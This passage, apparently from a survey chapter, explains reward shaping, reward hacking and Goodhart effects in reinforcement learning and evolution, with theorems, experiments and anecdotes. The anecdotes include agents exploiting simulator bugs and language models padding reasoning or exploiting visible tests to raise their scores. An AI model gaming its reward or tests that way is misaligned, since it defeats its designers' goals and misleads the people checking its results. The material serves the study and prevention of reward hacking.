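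F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent earns reward for moving to higher potential and pays it back when it moves down again. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. It also proves a converse: any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

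The first half of the proof is short. Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Everything cancels except the two ends:

total extra reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode goes on forever and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

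In the example, suppose the checkpoint has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0. Leaving the checkpoint then earns −1 and coming back earns 0.99. Discounted to the start, a lap is worth −1 + 0.99⁴, or about −0.04, and going round forever is worth exactly −1. The straight run to the finish also loses 1 on its first step, so it is worth 8.1. Finishing is therefore worth 9.1 more than going round forever, the same margin as with no bonus. No policy can raise its total by looping, although individual steps round a loop can still earn a positive reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

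When episodes end, the theorem also requires the potential to be zero in every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but nothing subtracts the potential added by the last step. Suppose a crash on the third step also ends the episode, at a spot with a potential of 10. The agent then keeps 10 × 0.99³, or about 9.7, which is more than it gets for finishing.

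Intermediate rewards can also change the task in language-model training. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on mathematics problems and used a second model to score each step of its reasoning. The first model learned to pad its solutions with empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji, because each one added a little to its reward. One of their remedies makes the reward the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, which keeps the total bounded however many steps the model writes.

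### The price of a neutral bonus

The cancellation that makes potential-based shaping safe also means that, if the base reward is zero except at the goal, every episode that ends without reaching the goal gets the same return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore leaves terminal potentials above zero, giving up the guarantee to try to speed up learning. *Tev* (2026), a system for training agents on long tasks, also gives up the guarantee so that partial progress counts, but it changes only the lower part of the ranking and keeps every successful attempt above every failed one.

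The limit is more severe for evolution, because an evolution strategy or genetic algorithm usually selects only on an episode's undiscounted total reward. With γ set to 1 and zero potential at the end, shaping adds the same constant to the total of every candidate that starts from the same state, so it doesn't affect which candidates are selected. An evolutionary search can benefit only from a bonus that changes the ranking of whole episodes, and the theorem does not cover such a bonus.

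### A valid potential can still teach badly

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which an agent in training doesn't have yet. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained an agent with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the single gap in a line of lava. The agent could see only the cells around it. They compared the base reward alone with three kinds of shaping. Two were potential-based, one using the straight-line distance to the goal and the other using the shortest path around the obstacles. The third was a naive bonus that rewarded the agent for getting closer in a straight line, with no penalty for moving away.

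| Training reward | Final success rate | Early training episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 28.9% |
| Naive bonus | 0% | 7.7% |

Each row averages ten runs with the larger of two fields of view, and "early" means the first 500,000 of three million steps. The naive bonus also failed in all ten runs on an easier task with a wall in place of the lava, so none of the 20 agents trained with it learned. They went in loops instead, because shuttling between two neighbouring cells gave a reward of about 2 after discounting, while reaching the goal gave at most 1.

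The shortest-path potential helped because it led the agent through the gap. The straight-line potential also satisfies the theorem, but it often points at the lava. It gave no detectable improvement over the base reward and more than doubled the early deaths. The deaths increased because the potential must be 0 at terminal states, which include lava. The potential was −1 at the start and rose to 0 at the goal, so an agent halfway to the goal earned about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. Over a whole episode the shaping adds up to the same amount whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never optimal, but an agent that still acts almost at random hasn't learned this yet.

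Even the better potential was unreliable. On the wall task, when the agent had a narrower view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential looped until time ran out and never learned the task, while every run without shaping learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected discounting, because it gave the agent a small reward at each step for staying far from the goal. They shifted the potential so that waiting reduced the agent's reward, but two of ten runs still failed. The cause is unknown, and ten runs per condition is a small sample.

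The ideal choice of Φ is the expected return from each state under the optimal policy, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a Q-learning agent with a table, like the one in Jueng's grid, shaping has the same effect on learning as filling the table with the potential before training starts. Φ therefore acts as a first guess at how good each state is, and the agent takes time to unlearn a bad guess.

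### Shaping on top of a wrong reward

By the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves whatever behaviour the base reward makes optimal, even if nobody wants it. If the CoastRunners score included a potential-based bonus for progress round the course, the lagoon would be as attractive as before. *medR* (2026), on reinforcement learning for medical treatment, argues that policy invariance is only desirable if the base reward already defines ideal behaviour. If it doesn't, the designer has to change the optimum on purpose.

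*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small test of this. A robot on a five-by-five grid has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt. It can vacuum up a patch and carry it to a bin, one at a time, or cover the patch with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that do not look dirty, so it rises by 1 either way. The true objective counts only dirt delivered to the bin. Osei first confirmed that the two measures diverge by running two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered everything averaged 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing, while the one that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 patches.

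Osei then trained a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) on the proxy plus potential-based shaping. The agent reached a sensor reading of 23, covered two patches and delivered none. A second agent also received a penalty of 2 for each patch it covered, and for still holding dirt when the episode ended. It reached 23 too, but covered no patches and delivered two of the four.

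The penalty targets the gap exactly. Every patch that raises the sensor reading ends up delivered, covered or still in the robot's grip, so

rise in proxy = patches delivered + patches covered or still held

For the second agent, the equation is 3 = 2 + 1. Since this agent covered nothing, it must have been holding the third patch at the end, although Osei says its policy involves no such abandonment. For the first agent, the equation is 2 = 0 + 2, which does not quite fit its reported reading, since 20 clean cells at the start plus two covered ones make 22. If a designer could cap the last term at K, deliveries would never fall more than K short of the rise in the proxy, but Osei did not train an agent under such a cap.

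The experiment is weaker evidence for the penalty than the comparison suggests. It used a single layout, and the second agent trained for 800 episodes while the first trained for 500. Half of each of the second agent's training batches also came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. These clearly mattered, because performance fell back towards that of the first agent in an earlier version where new experience gradually overwrote them. The penalty also has a more basic limit. According to the equation, anyone who can measure both the proxy and the penalty can subtract one from the other to get the true objective, so the penalty gives the agent the information that the proxy left out. This works only for a gap the designer has already found and can measure, and OpenAI did not know about the lagoon until the boat was circling in it.

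## What happens when an imperfect reward is optimised hard

Raising a proxy reward can make the true objective worse, which is a risk for designers who cannot find every gap in the proxy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. In reinforcement learning, the proxy return typically keeps rising during training, while the true return rises with it for a time and then falls.

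### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when the weaker assurance is possible. They write the true objective as a reward function too, so that every policy π has an expected proxy return J₁(π) and an expected true return J₂(π). The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π′) > J₁(π) and J₂(π′) < J₂(π)

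Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true return. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable.

Suppose a household robot can do three jobs, truly worth 3, 2 and 2, and the proxy omits the third. The proxy ranks the first job alone (proxy 3, true 3) above the other two together (proxy 2, true 4), so the pair is hackable. Whether this does harm depends on the robot's options. A robot with time for everything will do the first two jobs and perhaps neglect the third. But if it has time only for either the first job or the other two, the proxy ranks the wrong option higher. If the third job were worth only 1, leaving it out would be safe. The proxy values of any two sets of jobs are either equal or at least 1 apart, so adding the third job's value could cancel a difference but never reverse it.

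A reward can be hackable without being misspecified, as it probably was in Jueng's grid when the pit was worth +5.

The safe version of the three-job proxy also depends on the robot either always doing a job or never doing it, but policies in deep reinforcement learning usually assign probabilities to actions. A robot that does only the second job, one time in ten, has a proxy return and a true return of 0.2. A robot that always does the third job has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The first robot has the higher proxy return but the lower true return, so the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair.

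Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two are equivalent (they rank every policy in the same order) or one is trivial (it gives every policy the same return). The argument is simplest for agents that can choose at random, at the start, which of two policies to follow. If a pair is unhackable and neither reward is trivial, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two in different proportions gives a continuous scale from worst to best. Any other policy has the same proxy return as a mixture that follows the best policy with some probability α, and the same true return as a mixture that follows it with some probability β. If α is smaller than β, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts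 the assumption. If α is larger, the same mixture loses on the proxy but wins on the true reward, which is also a contradiction. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The theorem still holds if the agent is limited to nearly optimal policies, or to nearly deterministic ones, because both sets leave room to vary every action probability a little. If the agent is instead restricted to a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that there is a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a non-trivial proxy must either agree with the true reward or reverse it. The paper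 also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan inside an imperfect learned model of their environment, and restricting these agents to a finite set of policies does not guarantee an exception.

The theorem is sweeping partly because the definition of unhackability is so strict. A pair of reward functions is hackable if even one change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to make that change. The definition even counts behaviour with a high true return and a low proxy return, which training on the proxy would rarely discover. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. Hackability therefore establishes that optimisation could do harm, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does and how much.

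### Capability thresholds

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four environments: a traffic simulator, a model of COVID-19 restrictions, a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, scored them on the true reward, and varied network size by factors of 100 to 10,000. With five proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, it fell abruptly at a particular network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

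In one traffic task, the agent controls a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger networks learned to stop on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because cars on the motorway greatly outnumber those trying to join it. It also lengthened the average commute, because the people in the stopped car were stuck. Tests on small networks alone would not have revealed the problem with the proxy.

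Longer training, finer control over acceleration and better information about infections also lowered the true reward, though Pan and colleagues tested each in only one environment. In most cases where an agent hacked the proxy, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated, so correlation offered little protection. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

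The count of five depends on which reward is considered the true one. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment, so the supposedly misaligned agents kept patients healthier at greater expense. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used a similar insulin task with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. Without the first insulin task, the evidence for sudden drops is three traffic proxies and one COVID-19 proxy.

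Language-model studies from 2026 do not support a general rule that more capable systems hack more. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, and reports that the gap shrinks in stronger models but never closes. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the hacking rate under the better of two rewards fell from 25.5% to 11.9% as models grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The worse reward still favoured the wrong behaviour at the largest size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) did find a threshold in one coding environment, where hacking appeared only in models that had also begun to predict what the evaluator would accept.

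Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A program that meets its specification also passes the visible tests, so a strong coding model can get full marks without exploiting the tests. In the traffic task, merging cannot produce as high an average traffic speed as staying put, so a more skilled agent tends towards the exploit.

### Selection without a gradient also over-optimises

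Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall most carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied language models trained on a reward learned from comparisons, the method that Christiano and colleagues introduced. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and treated its score (the "gold" score) as the true reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the results.

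Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy separately with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and with best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and only the one the proxy scores highest is kept. Best-of-n uses no gradients and leaves the language model unchanged, but the gold score still rose and then fell, as it did with reinforcement learning.

To compare runs, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised system gives the same answers as the original with the same probabilities, and grows as its answers become less typical of the original. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. If d is the square root of the divergence, these curves fit the gold score R:

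Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α measures how fast the score rises at first, and β measures how strongly it then bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. That is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they learned almost nothing.

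A simple calculation shows how selection alone can do this. Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve and the proxy measures it perfectly, except that one answer in a thousand contains an oddity that gets it the top score regardless of the answer's quality.

| Answers to choose from | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one has the oddity | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
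| Average quality of the chosen answer (standard deviations above the mean) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0 |

A larger sample is more likely to contain the oddity, which the proxy then ranks first, even though nothing has learned to produce it. Evolutionary search can have the same problem, since Such and colleagues' genetic algorithm also generates a thousand candidates and keeps those with the highest scores. Avoiding gradients therefore doesn't protect against a faulty reward.

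Whether hard optimisation lowers quality depends on the kind of error in the proxy. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of quality, more selection never lowers the expected quality, but the proxy exaggerates the gain. When quality and error vary equally, half of each increase in the proxy score is real. Expected quality can fall if the errors are worse than this, such as when they are rare but very large, or when they grow as answers become less like those the proxy learned from. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the theory in terms of tails, meaning how common extreme values are. Optimisation stays useful if extreme quality is more common than extreme error, but becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become relatively more common. Earlier proofs assumed that error is independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The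 Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and found that dependence doesn't change the outcome when extremes of both are rare.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using divergence to compare optimisers. The two methods looked similar when gold score was plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. Larger language models did not over-optimise more, unlike the larger networks in Pan's traffic tasks. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, though two sizes are limited evidence. The design also leaves out errors in the gold model, which is itself a stand-in for what people want, so an answer that exploits a flaw in it would count as an improvement.

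Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the true score still rises and then falls with n under ordinary best-of-n, but keeps improving if the selection penalises answers that are unusual inputs for the reward model.

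Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their simplified model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. No method can then improve average quality by more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), since a larger budget risks over-optimising and a smaller one wastes data.

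Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak score grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This square root increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the experiment is stronger evidence that the peak score rises very slowly with more data than it is for the exact formula. They located each peak using the gold score, which a real designer cannot do.

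### Where the true return turns down, and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the downturn geometrically. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward. A reward function therefore amounts to a direction in the space of occupancy measures along which the return increases. The occupancy measures that the environment allows form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

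A hypothetical robot cleans up y patches of dirt an hour and hides x patches under a rug. The proxy is x + y, and the true reward is y − x/2. The robot can clean at most one patch an hour and hide at most three. Starting from x = y = 0, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to increase x and y equally, and at x = y = 1 the true reward has risen to 0.5. Cleaning has reached its limit there, so the robot can raise the proxy further only by hiding more dirt, and the path turns to follow the boundary y = 1. By x = 3, the proxy has doubled from 2 to 4 and the true reward has fallen to −0.5.

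The angle between the two reward directions is about 72 degrees in this example. The true reward rises at first whenever the angle is below 90 degrees, but a wider angle makes it more likely that hitting a boundary will turn the path in a direction that lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues optimised proxies in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, and the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random one, so this figure is weak evidence of how often rewards written by people fail. Poor exploration cannot explain the drops, because they used value iteration, which plans with full knowledge of the environment.

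Their early-stopping rule requires the designer to set an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction

In the robot example, the proxy's direction has length √2, or about 1.41, and θ is 72 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch, which is above the threshold, and by 1 along the boundary, which is below it, so training stops at the turn. If the designer had believed that the angle was at most 40 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.91 and training would have continued to the worst point.

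With a correct θ, the rule prevented every drop in the experiments. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as some reward within the allowed angle could start to fall, even if the real reward would have kept rising. Occupancy measures also take a lot of computation to estimate in large environments.

A more practical approach is to watch a separate evaluation during training. *EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping rules for language models trained on human feedback. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs that were hacking their reward and also ended 24.7% of the healthy ones, since the loss levels off in both. Of the runs stopped by a rule based on an evaluation score, 98.3% were hacking, and the rule ended only 1.5% of healthy runs. The evaluation has to be closer to the true objective than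 the training reward is, or it will miss the same exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures both the training reward and the true reward, and reports that the true reward levelled off or fell when cheating began. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict from earlier runs, before training starts, when cheating will begin, and its predictions carried over to other model sizes and learning rates.

### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

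Stopping early limits how far the agent moves, and a penalty can do the same throughout training. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. They call a reward a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define hacking as optimising a policy for the proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy. This definition is far more lenient than Skalse's, since a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking if it is at least as good as the starting point. It also fits the traffic example. Among human drivers, high speeds go with short commutes, and the correlation breaks down only because the agent stops on the slip road indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do.

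If the correlation is r, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Each gain is relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the new and base policies visit each state-action pair. It is the ratio of the new frequency to the base frequency, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. With a correlation of r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.375. With r = 0.4 the bound is slightly negative, so the true return might have fallen. To keep the bound high, the agent should maximise the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, so the penalty is heavier when the correlation is weaker.

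The usual penalty for language models is the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the trained policy and the base policy. Small changes in those probabilities can add up over a long episode. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states measures that drift directly. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising states is equivalent to penalising actions, and the remaining difference is that χ² rises much more steeply than KL for behaviour that was rare under the base policy.

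The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
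| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its base policy. With the penalty on visits, agents beat the base policy in all five environments, whereas the penalty on actions made almost no difference in the COVID-19 and insulin tasks. On COVID-19 restrictions, the penalised agent avoided hacking but still did far worse than one trained on the true reward. For the language model, the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. On the tomato grid, the penalised agent did better than the one trained on the true reward, so the latter must not have learned the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train the language model on the "true" reward because that was also a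 learned model, which could be hacked with enough optimisation.

Choosing the best penalty strength in this way requires the true reward, so the results make all the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did no better than stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The two results are compatible, because Laidlaw's table compares penalties with unpenalised training and not with a run stopped at its peak.

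Such a penalty also needs a base policy worth staying close to, which an agent learning a game from scratch does not have. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, instead has the agent give less weight to a reward when several estimates of its value, or several human ratings, differ widely. The method cut hacking by up to 93.6%, though it was tested in small environments with simulated raters. The method also assumes that a reward is most wrong where the estimates or ratings differ, but the people who watched the robot claw through a single camera might all have agreed, wrongly, that it was holding the object.

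## Exploits found by both reinforcement learning and evolution

Stopping early and penalising unfamiliar behaviour both limit how hard an agent optimises a faulty reward. Another option is to keep the reward and change the optimiser, for example by replacing reinforcement learning with evolution. Real optimisers rarely reach the maximum reward, so one might miss exploits that the other finds. If both did reach it, the change should not help much, because the behaviour with the highest total reward is the same under either method.

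Most of the evidence comes from two collections of anecdotes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 stories from people who work with evolutionary algorithms. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna and colleagues), contains 26 stories, mainly about reinforcement learning and language models.

Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the score from flaws in the environment. A flawed score rewards the wrong thing even if the simulation is perfect, so the designer has to rewrite it. When the environment is flawed, the agent can use a bug or a gap to earn a reasonable score in an unintended way, and the designer has to patch the environment. Both count as misspecification, since a perfect optimiser would find the unwanted behaviour in either case.

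### Bodies built to fall over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. On land, a creature's fitness was its average speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement but, as Lehman and colleagues recount, the creatures became tall and rigid and moved by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

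When a uniform pole topples about its foot, its centre moves sideways by half the pole's height. The centre of a 20-metre pole therefore averages 1 metre per second over the ten seconds, and doubling the height doubles the speed. The simulated physics was right, but the score was flawed because it rewarded speed that came from energy stored in the creature at the start. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

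Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. This sometimes produced a tall tower that never moved. He replaced that score with the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Evolution then produced a top-heavy pole that kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air. Some of these creatures scored nearly ten times better than the earlier jumpers.

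Dharna and colleagues point to Ha's *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018) as a reinforcement learning counterpart. Ha's algorithm adjusted the leg dimensions of simulated walkers along with their network weights to maximise the reward for moving forward. Ha kept every dimension within 75% of its original value, and warns that the method may produce unrealistic designs without this limit. The limit seems to have mattered, because in the easier two-legged task the widths of all four leg parts ended up at the minimum, a quarter of the original.

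The comparison between Sims and Ha is weaker than it appears because their optimisers are not very different. Ha calls the method REINFORCE, but it adds noise to the weights rather than the actions. It draws 192 complete sets of weights and body dimensions, runs each one 16 times, and learns only from the average total reward. This makes it almost an evolution strategy, as Ha more or less acknowledges.

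Schaff, Yunis and colleagues (2018) may offer a cleaner comparison in *Jointly Learning to Construct and Control Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One run produced a walker with long feet and even longer legs. It walked on its knees, which gave it a long stride. They do not describe this as a hack, and it is one only if the designer wanted the robot to walk on its feet.

### Free energy from simulators

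Some exploits would be impossible in a simulator that obeyed the laws of physics. Lehman and colleagues give several examples from evolution:

| What evolved | Exploit | Bug | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers | Twitched small body parts to reach impossible speeds | Errors built up when the simulator calculated fast motion | Patch to the simulator |
| Sims's jumpers | Knocked two corners of their own bodies together and shot into the air | Faulty handling of collisions | Patch to the simulator |
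| Soft robots | Shrank to a few cells and vibrated across the floor | Small bodies got coarse time steps, so they sank into the floor and the simulator pushed them out | More damping, a larger minimum size and a new time-step rule |
| Robots in the video game NERO | Wiggled their way up vertical walls | A little-known fault in the game engine | Patch by the game's developers |

Reinforcement learning agents found similar bugs in a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them, but neither team earned reward directly for using the objects. In early versions the ground had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added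 boundaries to the environment and a penalty to the reward for leaving the play area.

The teams then developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. After about 25 million episodes the hiders were barricading themselves in, and after another 75 million the seekers were using ramps to get over the barricades. Later, the seekers learned to jump onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to force a ramp through the outer wall at a certain angle, which put it out of the seekers' reach. The score correctly rewarded surfing seekers for finding the hiders, but the designers had assumed that simulated objects would behave like real ones. Dharna and colleagues mention no fix for either exploit.

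Reinforcement learning has also found an exploit like that of the NERO robots. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to walk through a wall that lacked a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes a game object solid. A scripted agent that followed its navigation system never found this shortcut. The researchers were looking for bugs, so the exploit was a success.

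### Outside help

An environment can also include things its designers don't consider part of the task. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to set the switches on a real circuit board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that turns a steady power supply into a regular wave, and they deliberately left out the capacitors that normally set its frequency. The fitness function rewarded circuits for producing any output, for oscillating at 25 kilohertz and for keeping a steady frequency.

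One circuit scored almost perfectly, although an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. Dharna and colleagues explain that it was a radio receiver, which used the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The fitness function sampled only 2 milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, so a signal that was steady only briefly could score as stable. The design also relied on the assumption that any wave coming out of the circuit had started there. Sampling for longer might have fixed the score and shielding the board might have fixed the environment, but Dharna and colleagues report neither.

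The reinforcement learning controller that strained the tokamak's coils also exploited real hardware in a way its designers had not ruled out. The researchers fixed the problem by removing the controller's access to those coils and retraining it.

Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge without intermediate rewards. The reward rose during training, as the researchers had hoped, but the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought fairly well. The researchers had assumed that when a team won, the trained agents had done the fighting. They changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. Dharna and colleagues would have classified the case under flawed scores if the researchers had penalised the handover instead, so the classification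 depends partly on which fix the designers choose.

An evolved player also won matches indirectly in a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. According to Lehman and colleagues, it placed its mark so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory trying to represent the board, crashed and forfeited.

### Playing inside a learned model of Doom

Sometimes the environment is a neural network. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one network to compress frames from the video game Doom and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then used the evolution strategy CMA-ES to train a small controller entirely inside this model. The controller had to dodge monsters' fireballs and was scored on how long the player survived.

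The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it, which is impossible in the real game. The score was reasonable, but the model's predictions were reliable only in situations like those in its training data, and the controller's movements led to situations unlike them. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber liken to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

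To make exploits harder to find, they made the model less predictable by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never fired whatever the player did, so the controller had nothing to learn. Higher temperatures made exploits harder to find, but above a certain point the game became too difficult for the controller to learn anything. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, reports that agents that did well at higher temperatures generally did better in the real game too. Finding the right temperature still requires testing in the real game.

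### What the anecdotes can and cannot establish

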